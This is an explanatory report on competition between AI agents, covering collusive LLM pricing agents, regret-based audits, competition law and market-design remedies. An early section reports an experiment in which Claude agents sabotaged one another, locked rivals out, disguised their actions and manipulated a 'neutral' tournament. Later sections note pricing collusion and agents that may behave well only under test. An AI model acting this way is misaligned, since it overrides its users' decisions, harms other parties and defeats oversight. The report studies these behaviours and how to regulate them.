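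None of the models competed against a rival that kept adapting, but El and Zou did test the two training methods against each other. Llama's two trained versions had each beaten the original by about 6 points in sales, but against each other they split the votes 50.5 to 49.5. So when both sellers train their models, the advantage almost disappears. Each has paid for training, and customers read slightly more false claims than before.

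### Three agents and one program

Sometimes the competitors can attack each other directly. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had orders to rewrite one shared program, one copy in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. All three could access the machine the program ran on, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

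All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, interfered with each other's access and sometimes disguised what they were doing, while protecting their own work. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- force, where one agent locked the others out;
- passivity, where all but one agent gave up;
- truce, where all three agreed on how to end the conflict;
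- not settled within the four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Sonnet 5 came second, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a forum post about the experiment. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

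Before a truce, the agents typically worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then left messages in the shared files, explained the conflict, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. An agent running Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity but it had not. Anthropic suspects that a model needs to consider how others will react and have the judgement to stop when its instructions no longer make sense. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating.

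In some runs with the two Mythos models, the truce came only after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

Several Mythos 5 truces were tournaments in which the agents agreed to test the program's performance in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win, then proposed measures that would look neutral to the others. The other two agents then gave up the tasks their users had set.

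*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that two of the three users got nothing. That was unavoidable, since the shared program could end up in only one language. The commentary's better objection is that the agents made the choice themselves. The users might have picked Go because their staff knew it, for example, and a speed test that Rust was likely to win would ignore that. Other agents asked a human, which leaves the decision with the people it affects.

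The experiment is weak evidence about how often such fights happen. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired it, but gives no details. As the commentary notes, the researchers deliberately assigned incompatible tasks and gave the agents administrator rights, a combination that is rare in normal use. Each run also used three copies of the same Claude model, which may find it easier to guess each other's motives than agents from different companies would.

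### Who would gain by stopping

The wasteful spending in the contest model is an equilibrium, and high-speed trading seems to come close to one. A firm that stopped investing in speed would lose nearly all its races, while the others would go on much as before. The exchange data do not prove that each firm spends the amount that is best for it, because they leave out the relevant costs. Still, the firms have run these races for years, know roughly what they earn from them, and can adjust their spending.

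El and Zou's win rates suggest an equilibrium in which both sellers train their models, though El and Zou do not test for one. If Llama's results held in a real market, a seller that trained its model while its rival did not would win 55.9% of customers. The rival would get 44.1% until it trained its own model, which would return both to 50%. If 5.9% of customers are worth more than training costs, each seller does better by training whatever its rival does, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma. The false claims are less likely to last, because a seller could filter out most of them for a small loss of sales, and might prefer to if regulators fined sellers for them.

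Anthropic's agents had no stated payoffs, so their behaviour is harder to classify. The fights that lasted four hours were probably not equilibria, since any agent could have asked a human which language to use and lost little by doing so. A fight that ends in a lockout is stable afterwards only because the losers can no longer act.

The truces do not look like equilibria either, if each agent counts only its own task. An agent with administrator rights could break the truce, lock out the other two and finish the job. Mythos 5's agents mostly kept the truces anyway, so they seem to have given weight to something besides their instructions. This benefited the three users as a group. If each user values the program in their preferred language at £900, a contest among three equal players leaves each with an expected £100, while drawing lots would leave each with an expected £300.

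A user who cared only about the migration would still do best with an agent that broke the truce, as long as the other two users' agents kept it. If all three users chose such agents, whichever agent locked the others out first would get the program, and each user would have a reason to pay for a faster agent.

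## Rules for a single pricing agent: competition law and regret tests

An owner whose agent keeps prices high has no reason to restrain it, so any restraint has to come from a rule. The simplest rule would apply to each seller's agent separately. A regulator could then check one agent at a time, and an owner could comply without knowing what its rivals were doing. But in competition law, courts mostly look for something that happened between the sellers.

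### Why courts look for an agreement

The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) traces how courts have interpreted it. In 1939 and 1946 the Supreme Court found illegal collusion without proof of an explicit agreement, but later rulings require one. In 1993 the Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

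In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, accepted that high parallel prices are undesirable, but he doubted that a court could order a firm to ignore how its rivals would probably respond to its prices. A shop that keeps its price at £4 because it expects the shop next door to match any cut is only anticipating its rival's response. US courts therefore require evidence, in addition to parallel prices, that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

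EU and UK law prohibit both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without quite reaching an agreement. The second term is broader, and can cover a firm that merely receives a rival's pricing plans. But the EU's courts accept that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or what it expects them to do. A seller that watches public prices and responds to them is therefore usually safe in Europe as well as in the US.

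This means the law does not cover most of the pricing agents in the experiments. The vending-machine agent organised its cartel through messages that a court could read, but Lee's four Claude sellers reached high prices without leaving such evidence.

### When rivals share software

The legal position changes if competitors use the same pricing software, because the software can carry information between them. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. Attorney General Merrick Garland argued that "using software as the sharing mechanism does not immunize this scheme". In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which the software would stop using competitors' current confidential data to set rents and would train only on data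 at least a year old.

California and New York passed laws on algorithmic pricing in 2025. California's applies to pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another firm into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. New York's covers only residential rents. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several landlords and recommends a rent.

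In 2024, San Francisco adopted what Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) describe in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* as an outright ban on algorithmic rent-setting. They object that a ban also removes software that would have made landlords compete harder.

The state laws cover sellers connected by a single supplier. Two sellers are still free to arrive at a high price if each runs its own agent and sees only the other's public prices.

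### Two kinds of regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test for those sellers. They treat a seller as competing if it sets the most profitable price it can given its rivals' prices. A seller that keeps passing up profitable price cuts may be colluding. The auditor can measure the profit a seller has passed up, called its regret, without asking what the seller intended.

The result depends on which alternatives the auditor considers. External regret compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by posting the best single price throughout. No-regret learners keep this regret low. Swap regret, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned under the best replacement rule, such as "whenever you posted £4, post £3 instead". Each price can have its own replacement. Replacing every price with the same one is also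 a replacement rule, so swap regret is never lower than external regret.

Suppose two shops sell a downloadable guide that costs nothing to supply. Each day 100 customers, each willing to pay up to £4, buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. Prices are in whole pounds from £1 to £4. Both shops post £4 on Monday and £2 on Tuesday and Wednesday, so each takes £200, £100 and £100, or £400 in all. If one shop had posted the same price on all three days while the other kept its actual prices, the first shop would have taken the following amounts.

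| Single price | Monday (rival at £4) | Tuesday (rival at £2) | Wednesday (rival at £2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £100 | £100 | £100 | £300 |
| £2 | £200 | £100 | £100 | £400 |
| £3 | £300 | £0 | £0 | £300 |
| £4 | £200 | £0 | £0 | £200 |

No single price would have earned the shop more than £400, so its external regret is zero. But if it had charged £3 whenever it charged £4, and kept its £2 prices, it would have taken £300 on Monday and £500 in total. Its swap regret is therefore £100, or £33.33 a day. The same is true of the other shop.

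The shops could repeat this pattern for years and both pass a test of external regret. They could post £4 on up to half of all days, raising the average price to as much as £3, and neither shop would have earned more by charging a single fixed price throughout. Neither £3 nor £4 can be an equilibrium price on a single day, because a shop would gain by undercutting the other. When both charge £2, neither gains by cutting its price to £1, since it would still bring in £100.

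Hartline, Long and Zhang reach the same conclusion for a seller with private information. Seller 1 can recognise customers who value both sellers' goods at no more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. No single price would earn it more, because it would lose either its low-price sales or its high-price ones. A swap test still detects the problem, since the seller would earn more by posting 0.60 whenever it now posts 0.66.

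The 2025 refinement shows that this can happen without private information while software is learning. In its example, one seller uses a standard type of no-regret learner, and the other steers that learner into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could in competition, and the external regret of both tends to zero.

Another advantage of swap regret is that it does not penalise sellers for changing their prices together. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher. A test for parallel pricing would flag them, even though each hotel's weekday price can be the best reply to weekday conditions.

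### From low regret to low prices

If every shop has zero swap regret, each price a shop posts must be a best reply to the prices its rival charged on the days the shop posted that price. The pattern of play is then a correlated equilibrium. In the example with whole-pound prices, this condition rules out high prices one at a time.

A shop that posts £4 makes sales only when its rival also posts £4. If the rival does so on a share q of the days when the shop posts £4, the shop takes an average of £200q a day on those days. Posting £3 instead would have brought in at least £300q a day, so the shop has regret if q is above zero. If q is zero, the shop sells nothing on those days, and posting £1 would have brought in at least £50 a day. The shop has regret in both cases, so neither shop can be posting £4.

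Once £4 is ruled out, £3 is the highest price left, and the same argument rules it out too. A shop that ties at £3 takes £150 but could take £200 by charging £2. The argument stops at £2, where undercutting no longer pays. With smaller price steps, it stops closer to zero, but always two steps above it.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) uses a related condition and proves that every algorithm with no swap regret meets it, while some that guarantee only low external regret do not.

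The conclusion holds only if every seller passes and regret stays low over a long period. The threshold also matters, because an auditor who tolerated a swap regret of £5 a day would let both shops post £4 on one day in twenty. In markets with more complicated demand, a correlated equilibrium need not have the same prices as the one-shot equilibrium. Hartline and colleagues count any correlated equilibrium as competitive, so in those markets prices that pass the test are competitive partly by definition.

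The test would flag many of the sellers in the earlier experiments. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, two Q-learners that both charge 1.77 earn 0.321 each per round. Either could earn 0.351 by charging 1.60 while the other stayed at 1.77. Four sellers at 1.91, the average price of Lee's Claude sellers, earn 0.194 each, and one of them could earn 0.293 by dropping to 1.54. An auditor could apply the test without deciding whether the Q-learners were punishing each other or had failed to learn. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) presents this as a feature of the definition, which covers both sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes and sellers that learn strategies such as tit-for-tat.

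The regret test would also catch sellers whose pricing hurts only their owners. The impatient GPT-5-mini agents that charged 1.05 earned about 0.025 a round and could have earned 0.080 by charging 1.33, so they would fail for pricing too low. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that an algorithm that optimises badly will fail even if it isn't colluding. They see little harm in this, since good algorithms are easy to find and a firm has no business reason to use a bad one. But customers benefit from the low prices and might be worse off if these sellers had to pass the test.

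### What the auditor would need

A seller's records show how much it sold at the price it posted, but not how much it would have sold at other prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang solve this with random pricing. The agent draws each price from a probability distribution and records the distribution, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold. An auditor can use these records to estimate sales at the other prices, without the source code or the rivals' records.

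Suppose a shop has a 10% chance of posting £3 each day and would sell 60 guides at that price. The auditor counts 60/0.10 = 600 sales on days when the shop posts £3 and zero on all other days. The average is 60, which is correct. The auditor can make the same estimate for every price. By weighting each day by how likely the shop was to post £4, the auditor can also estimate what £3 would have earned in place of £4.

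Estimates of this kind are noisy when a price is rare. With k possible prices, each of which the seller posts with a probability of at least π, the auditor has enough data after

2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k·P/ε)² · (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where P is the highest price, ε the margin of error in the regret, and α the accepted chance of a wrong result. A round here is one offer to one buyer. With four prices, a 5% minimum for each, a margin of error of 10% of the highest price and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about 9.1 million rounds. With ten prices, a 1% minimum and a margin of 5%, it is 6.8 billion.

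These figures are upper bounds, so a real audit might need much less. Still, the method suits a large online marketplace far better than a landlord with a hundred flats, and Hartline and colleagues recommend it for markets with frequent transactions.

Random prices also cost the seller money. Posting each of four prices at least 5% of the time can mean choosing at random in 20% of rounds, which may add more regret than the audit is meant to detect. Lowering the minimum to 1% cuts this to 4% of rounds but raises the data requirement from 9.1 million rounds to about 211 million.

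The 2025 refinement removes the need to post every price. If a seller never posts a particular price, the auditor assumes the highest sales at that price that are consistent with the data. Sales cannot rise with the price, so if a shop posts £2.99 but never £3.00, the auditor assumes it would sell as much at £3.00 as at £2.99, which adds almost nothing to its regret. If a shop posts only £2 and £4, the auditor assumes it could have sold as much at £3 as at £2, which can add more to its regret. Hartline and colleagues call the result pessimistic regret, and it puts the burden of proof on the seller.

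They also suggest a method for the many agents that never state a distribution. If an agent's behaviour changes slowly, the auditor can pool its prices over a period and use their frequencies. Some language-model agents would not need this method, since the more competitive agents in *How language model agents reshape price competition* already stated a probability for each price, which is almost exactly the record an auditor wants.

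Costs are harder to check, so a seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost that the regulator considers plausible. The two Q-learners at 1.77 have a true cost of 1 per unit, but if it were 1.34, 1.77 would be the one-shot equilibrium price and their regret would be zero. They could therefore pass by acting as if their costs were a third higher. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found in simulations that Q-learners with high prices failed when the auditor had a narrow range of possible costs that included the true one, and passed when the range extended far above it. They propose that regulators investigate costs case by case, and that suppliers of pricing software log the costs sellers enter.

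### High prices without a threat

Low swap regret by one seller does not bring prices down. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets all the demand, the good costs nothing to supply, and the highest possible price, 1, is also the monopoly price. Seller 1 uses a learning algorithm with no regret of either kind. Seller 2 draws its price from the same distribution in every round, regardless of what seller 1 does.

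Suppose first that seller 2 picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If seller 1 charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. Seller 1, the learner, therefore settles at 0.50 and earns 0.25 a round. Seller 2 sells whenever its price is lower and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

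Seller 2 can do better by choosing its distribution carefully. For instance, it can make the probability that its price exceeds p equal to 0.37/p, for every p from 0.37 up to almost 1. Seller 1 then earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 whatever it charges in that range. If seller 2 posts very high prices slightly more often, seller 1 does best near the top. For a market with 100 possible prices, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best distribution numerically. The learner ends up charging 0.98, each seller earns about 0.36 a round, and buyers pay about 0.73 on average. As the number of prices grows, the average approaches 2/e, or 0.74. (The guarantees they prove for all no-regret learners are far weaker, around a hundredth of the monopoly revenue for seller 2.)

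The two sellers do very differently in an audit.

| | Seller 1 (learner) | Seller 2 (fixed distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| Earns per round | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Could have earned with one price | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| External regret | About 0: passes | About 0.61: fails |
| Swap regret | About 0: passes | At least 0.61: fails |

Seller 1 passes because 0.98 is the best reply to seller 2's distribution. Seller 2 fails both tests because seller 1 always charges 0.98, so seller 2 could have charged 0.97 and sold to everyone. The result therefore does not contradict the argument that prices fall when all sellers have low swap regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply in this way, noting that the manipulating seller would fail the audit.

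But seller 2 could not have collected the extra 0.61. If it had started charging 0.97 every time, the learner would soon have moved to 0.96, and the two would have undercut each other until almost no profit was left. Regret leaves this out because it holds the rival's past prices fixed. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if seller 1 uses any algorithm with no swap regret and seller 2 uses the right fixed distribution, neither can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. The auditor would fail seller 2 even though its owner had almost nothing to gain by choosing a different algorithm.

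Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this consequence. They consider it a problem for pricing when algorithms take rivals' reactions into account, since such algorithms can settle on prices that are not best replies in each round. Here both sellers optimise and neither threatens the other, whereas economists have usually attributed high prices to either threats or a failure to optimise.

Seller 2 would be hard to legislate against because it has made no agreement and does not look at its rival's prices, so formally it is as independent as a seller can be. Its owner may have chosen the distribution because of how the learner would respond, but an effective audit would have to prohibit the distribution whatever the reason. That prohibition is close to the order Breyer thought no court could give, although an auditor with a regret formula would at least have a definite rule to enforce.

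The regret test can still work as a rule for a whole market, but a single seller's pass is weak evidence of the prices buyers will pay. A regulator that audited only sellers with sophisticated software might miss the one that matters, since seller 2 needs only a table of random numbers. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices in this simple market would become competitive, even without a test of swap regret, if both sellers used common types of no-regret learner, such as those that gradually shift towards whatever has earned most so far.

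### Can a law require independence?

An alternative to testing outcomes is to require that competing algorithms exchange no information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that this requirement would also prohibit good learning algorithms.

Their argument uses the gap between the two kinds of regret. If a seller earns more than any single price would have earned, its price changes must have matched changes in its rivals' prices, so it had useful information about them. Learning algorithms can produce such patterns by reacting only to their own profits. The researchers prove that for any algorithm with no swap regret, and any opponent that shifts gradually between options, there are games in which play never comes close to an equilibrium free of such information. A rule against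 all such information would therefore conflict with learning that brings swap regret to zero. They apply this criticism to the California and New York laws, among others.

The theorem shows that such games exist, but ordinary price competition may not be one of them. The same paper cites proofs that some learners reach the one-shot equilibrium in simple pricing markets, where no useful information remains. The two state laws are also narrower than a ban on all implicit information, since they concern software that several firms share. The objection is stronger against proposals to make every algorithm act independently. Independence would be hard to define, and requiring it literally would not stop seller 2.

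### Instructions, monitoring and certificates

An owner or a regulator could instead try to change the agent itself. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested the easiest method, which is to add a sentence or two to the prompt warning that the market is monitored. He used the two prompts from the GPT-4 experiment, one of which reminds the agent that undercutting its competitor usually increases sales volume. The agents used the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, and he ran each combination seven times.

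| Prompt | Average price without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder about lower prices | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Reminder about lower prices | 1.40 | 1.45 |

The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Under the first prompt, the warning lowered the average price from 57% to 24% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. A penalty that reduced the agents' profits when prices were high lowered the figure to 8%. Under the second prompt, prices were already slightly below the competitive level, and the warning made little difference.

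The choice between the two prompts changed the price by 33% of cost, more than twice as much as the warning did. An owner who had to include a warning could therefore more than offset its effect in the rest of the prompt, without mentioning collusion. Seven runs with one model are too few to establish how large these effects are in general, but a better-worded warning would have the same weakness, because the owner would still write the rest of the prompt.

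Garra changed the agents' instructions but did not retrain the model. Training might be harder for an owner to undo, but the developer would need to decide what to train against. Penalising talk of cartels would have missed Lee's GPT sellers, which charged high prices without such talk. Swap regret would be a better target because the developer can compute it in a simulated market. A model trained this way could still meet a seller like seller 2.

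An auditor has to check an agent's prices as well as its stated reasoning, because an agent can state its reasoning candidly and still set prices above the competitive level. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found this with models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A regulator could also require a certificate before an agent goes into use. Hartline, Wang and Zhang list several ways to issue one. Experts could read the source code, or the seller could submit a formal proof that its algorithm meets a specification. The regulator could run the agent through a fixed set of test markets. Or it could require a "pricing wrapper", proposed by Chassang and Ortner, a second program attached to the pricing algorithm to make sure the combination has low regret.

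Reading the code is expensive, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little about a large neural network. Test markets can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations an agent will meet, and an agent might behave well only when it recognises a test, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars limited their emissions when they detected one. The result would also depend on the test opponents. Lee's Claude sellers earned far more against Gemini than against DeepSeek, so the same agent could look like a monopolist in one test and a reasonable competitor in another.

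A proof of low swap regret avoids this because it holds against every rival. Algorithms with such proofs have been known since the 2000s. A language model has no such proof, and its developer may replace it within months, so for now it would need the wrapper or a continuing audit of its sales. Even a wrapped agent would end up charging 0.98 against seller 2's distribution, so certification would have to cover every seller in the market, including those that set prices with a spreadsheet.

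## Rules for the whole system: verified equilibria, changed payoffs and enforced norms

If every seller's agent had low swap regret, prices in the simple markets above would fall to the competitive level. On Braess's network, drivers whose agents met the same requirement would all use the link, and each trip would take 2 minutes instead of 1.5. Both outcomes are equilibria, but whether an equilibrium is good depends on the game.

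The map game proves that the specification "each agent maximises its principal's payoff" does not guarantee a good joint outcome. Both agents fully meet it, yet the shops take only £200 of a possible £320. A theoretical paper from the *Institutional AI* project makes the same point about collusion, which can arise because each agent faithfully pursues the goal it was given.

A game's equilibria stay the same as long as the agents' available choices, payoffs, information and means of commitment do. A rule that removes a bad equilibrium must therefore change at least one of these. Closing the link on Braess's network limits what agents can choose, as do trading in batches and a regret test, which prohibits some ways of setting prices. A toll changes the agents' payoffs, and a private random number changes what they know.

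### Checking the equilibria in advance

Engineers can verify an ordinary program by model checking, in which software examines every possible run of a simplified model of it. They state the requirement in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. For example, G ¬crash means the program never crashes.

In *Rational Verification*, Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) argue that this approach does not suit agents with different principals. Each agent has its own goal, so no single specification defines correct behaviour for all of them, and many possible runs will never happen because no sensible agent would bring them about. Their example is eBay, where auctions end at a fixed time, so bidders wait until the last moment. A check that ignored what bidders want could not predict this.

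Rational verification takes the agents' goals as input and checks whether a property holds in some Nash equilibrium, or in every one. Suppose two agents share a server that can complete one job per round. In each round, an agent either sends a job or waits. If only one sends a job, the server completes it, but if both do, both jobs fail. Agent 1 wants to keep getting jobs done forever. In temporal logic this is G F done₁, which means that at every point, another of its jobs will eventually be done. Agent 2 wants G F done₂, and the designer wants both goals to be met.

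Some equilibrium has this property, because the agents can take turns, but not every equilibrium does. If both agents send in every round, no job is ever done, and an agent that waited would only let the other's job through. The agents could also stay idle forever in equilibrium, if each would respond to a single job from the other by sending in every round from then on. An agent that sent a job would get that one done and then no more, so its goal would still fail.

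Now suppose the server accepts agent 1's jobs only in odd rounds and agent 2's only in even rounds. Ordinary model checking would still find a run where the property fails, because both agents might wait forever. But that run is no longer an equilibrium. Each agent can meet its goal by sending in all of its own rounds, whatever the other does, so every equilibrium now has the property.

The server's operator can enforce this rule by checking who sent each job, but that requires reliable identities. If each registered agent gets a turn, a user with ten agents will get ten of every eleven turns when their only rival has one agent.

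### What the check costs and assumes

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* describes a tool called EVE that performs both checks.

 It can also work out strategies that form an equilibrium, according to the 2020 paper.

Rational verification can take a very long time. For ordinary model checking with this kind of logic, the worst-case time roughly doubles with each symbol added to the formula. *On computational tractability for rational verification*, by Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, describes rational verification as "2EXPTIME-complete", which means that the worst-case time grows as an exponential of an exponential. If a formula with n symbols took 2^(2^n) steps, each added symbol would square the number of steps, from about 4 billion for five symbols to about 18 billion billion for six.

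The difficulty of verification depends on what the agents maximise. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) considers agents that each maximise a long-run average payoff, which is closer to what a pricing agent does. Checking whether some equilibrium has a given property is then PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as ordinary model checking with the same logic. Checking whether every equilibrium has the property is no harder, because this is true exactly when no equilibrium violates it. But when agents maximise the probability of meeting their goals in a game with chance events, Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every case.

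The designer also has to know each agent's goals. *Rational Verification*, a later survey by Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, treats these goals as an input, as the original paper does. In the queue example, G F done₁ is satisfied if agent 1's jobs finish in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, although its user would not be happy with the growing gaps. Wooldridge and colleagues mention richer alternatives, such as giving weights to several formulas, but someone still has to write these down for every agent.

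The agents also have to reach an equilibrium. A check of the two-road game would have found that drivers split evenly in every pure equilibrium, but the language models in the traffic experiment put 47 drivers on one road.

Guarantees about repeated price competition would mostly fail the check. Two patient map shops can sustain £4 by threatening to post £2 for ever, so low prices are not guaranteed in every equilibrium. The designer learns that the market needs a different rule, but the check does not identify one.

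### Contracts between agents

Agents can change their own payoffs if they can sign binding contracts. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let reinforcement learners agree to transfer rewards to each other under conditions set in advance. They prove that, if the agents observe everything and can choose from a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total payoff. (Subgame-perfect equilibria do not depend on threats that nobody would carry out.) In their experiments, standard learning algorithms learned socially optimal behaviour in games that modelled traffic, pollution and shared resources.

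A contract could solve the problem on Pigou's two roads without a toll collector. Suppose all 1,000 drivers value a minute at 20p and agree that each driver on the narrow road pays 5p, worth a quarter of a minute, to be shared among those on the wide road. With 500 drivers on each road, those on the narrow road spend half a minute driving and pay 5p, while those on the wide road spend a minute and receive 5p. Counting the payment as time, everyone's trip takes the equivalent of 45 seconds instead of a minute, and nobody gains by changing roads.

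But a driver who didn't sign could spend half a minute on the narrow road and pay nothing, so each driver would rather stay out while the other 999 sign. The contract could be written to take effect only if all 1,000 drivers sign, so that one refusal would put everyone back to a full minute. That removes the reason to refuse, but it also lets any one driver block the contract, and the contract would not bind a newcomer the next day.

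Whoever enforces the contract must be able to see which road each signatory took and move money between signatories. For software agents, the enforcer could be the platform they run on or a program that holds a deposit from each user.

The total that the theorem maximises includes only the payoffs of the agents in the game. The two map shops could agree that whichever undercuts the other must pay it £120. An undercutter would then keep £80 of its £200, and the shop at £4 would receive £120, more than the £100 it could earn by also posting £2. Each agent would therefore post £4 whatever it expected the other to do, and both shops would gain at their customers' expense. A court would not enforce this price-fixing agreement, but a program holding both shops' deposits could.

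### Platforms that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can change sellers' payoffs by choosing which of them buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut prices. In theory, such rules can greatly benefit buyers even if the sellers are extremely patient and want to collude. In simulations with Q-learners, the rules could help both buyers and the platform, but the platform might have to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally to achieve these gains.

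A simple rule may fail, as in the example of the map shops. Showing customers only the cheaper shop would change nothing, because they already buy from it. The shops can still keep the price at £4 by threatening to answer any cut with a price of £2 for ever.

Now suppose customers see only the shop that undercuts, for as long as it keeps its price at £2. The other shop can no longer punish it by matching the cut. The undercutting shop takes £200 every day instead of £160, so cutting the price pays however much it values future income.

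The rule is unfair to the other shop, which loses all its sales even if it also posts £2. If that shop closes, the platform will have to control a monopolist. When products differ, hiding one also keeps it from buyers who would have preferred it. A platform would probably want to give the favoured shop a milder advantage than the complete exclusion of its rival.

This rule requires much less information than a regret audit, because the platform already sees the posted prices and does not need to know sellers' costs or read their source code. But sellers could post a low price and add fees at checkout, or keep prices high on another site. Buyers' AI agents could also weaken the rule if they searched every seller directly and ignored the platform's ranking. And a platform that earns a percentage of each sale may not want prices to fall.

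### Steering learners with signals

A traffic authority could try to change what the agents learn without changing the routes or the travel times. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) tested this on Q-learners on Braess's network with the link open. In each round, a recommender sent each agent one of several signals, which can be thought of as colours. The agents were not told to obey the signals, but each kept a separate estimate of every route's travel time for each colour and usually took the route with the lowest estimate for the colour it had just received.

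The recommender knew all these estimates. If some colour made an agent prefer the north or south route, the recommender could send that colour. If every colour made the agent prefer the link, the recommender sent the colour for which a slow trip would most increase the agent's estimate of the link's travel time. For example, if an agent expects the link to take 1.2 minutes when it sees red and 1.7 when it sees blue, and the trip will really take 1.8, sending red produces the larger correction.

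More colours give the recommender more chances to find one that works. If each colour had an independent 10% chance of making an agent avoid the link, the chance that at least one would work is 27% with three colours and more than 99.99% with 93.

The researchers ran groups of 100 to 900 agents for 10,000 rounds, 40 times for each setting, and gradually reduced the agents' random choices to zero. Average travel time came very close to the optimum of 1.5 minutes with 93 signals, but with three it was about the same as with no recommender. Random signals led to longer travel times than no signals, and with three random signals the agents ended up at the equilibrium of 2 minutes. A signal that never changed had no effect, because agents used the same estimates every time.

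Carissimo and colleagues call the recommender's knowledge "God-like" and accept that no real system would have it. A real recommender would have to predict each agent's choices from its past behaviour. They also suspect that signals cannot steer no-regret learners, though payments can.

This suspicion seems right for Braess's network, where no signal can make the link a bad choice for a single driver. The scheme works only while the agents are wrong about the link, and any user can undo part of it by installing a better agent.

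Steering also raises a question of honesty. In further tests, each signal recommended a route, and the researchers called it misaligned if the agent had learned to respond by taking a different one. The recommender that cut travel times most relied heavily on misaligned signals, and one that avoided them where possible usually produced longer trips. Carissimo and colleagues also warn that an operator could use the method to steer agents towards any objective, not just shorter trips.

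### A public list of offences and fines

*Institutional AI* tests sanctions on language models that divide markets between them. It copies a 2024 experiment by Lin and co-authors, in which two firms made the same two products and chose quantities instead of prices. In the original market, each firm could make up to 100 units in total. The first firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the second firm's costs were the reverse. If the two firms together made Q units of a product, its price was 100 − Q/2.

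At the one-round equilibrium, each firm makes about 46.7 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 26.7 of the other. Both prices are $63.33 and each firm earns $1,444. If each firm makes only the product it can make more cheaply, its best output is 60 units, which sell at $70 and earn it $1,800. This isn't an equilibrium of a single round, because a firm could earn another $200 by also making 20 units of its rival's product, and the rival would lose $600.

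A sanction deters division if

p · S ≥ collusive profit − competitive profit,

where p is the probability that the conduct leads to a sanction and S is the expected size of the sanction. Here the difference is $356 a round. If one round in five led to a sanction, it would have to cost about $1,780.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, each prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms. In the third, a public file listed the states a firm could be in (active, warned, fined, suspended), every permitted move between them, and the ways back to good standing. One program checked the market data for signs of coordination, and another applied the sanctions in the file and logged each step. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then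 100%, with a minimum of $200. Every round, each firm's prompt included the status of that firm and its rival.

Each pair of agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The six possible pairings, including each model with itself, had 15 runs each per condition. A tier from 0 to 4 (complete division) summarised how far each firm specialised in one product, and how far one firm dominated each product's sales, compared with the equilibrium.

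| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

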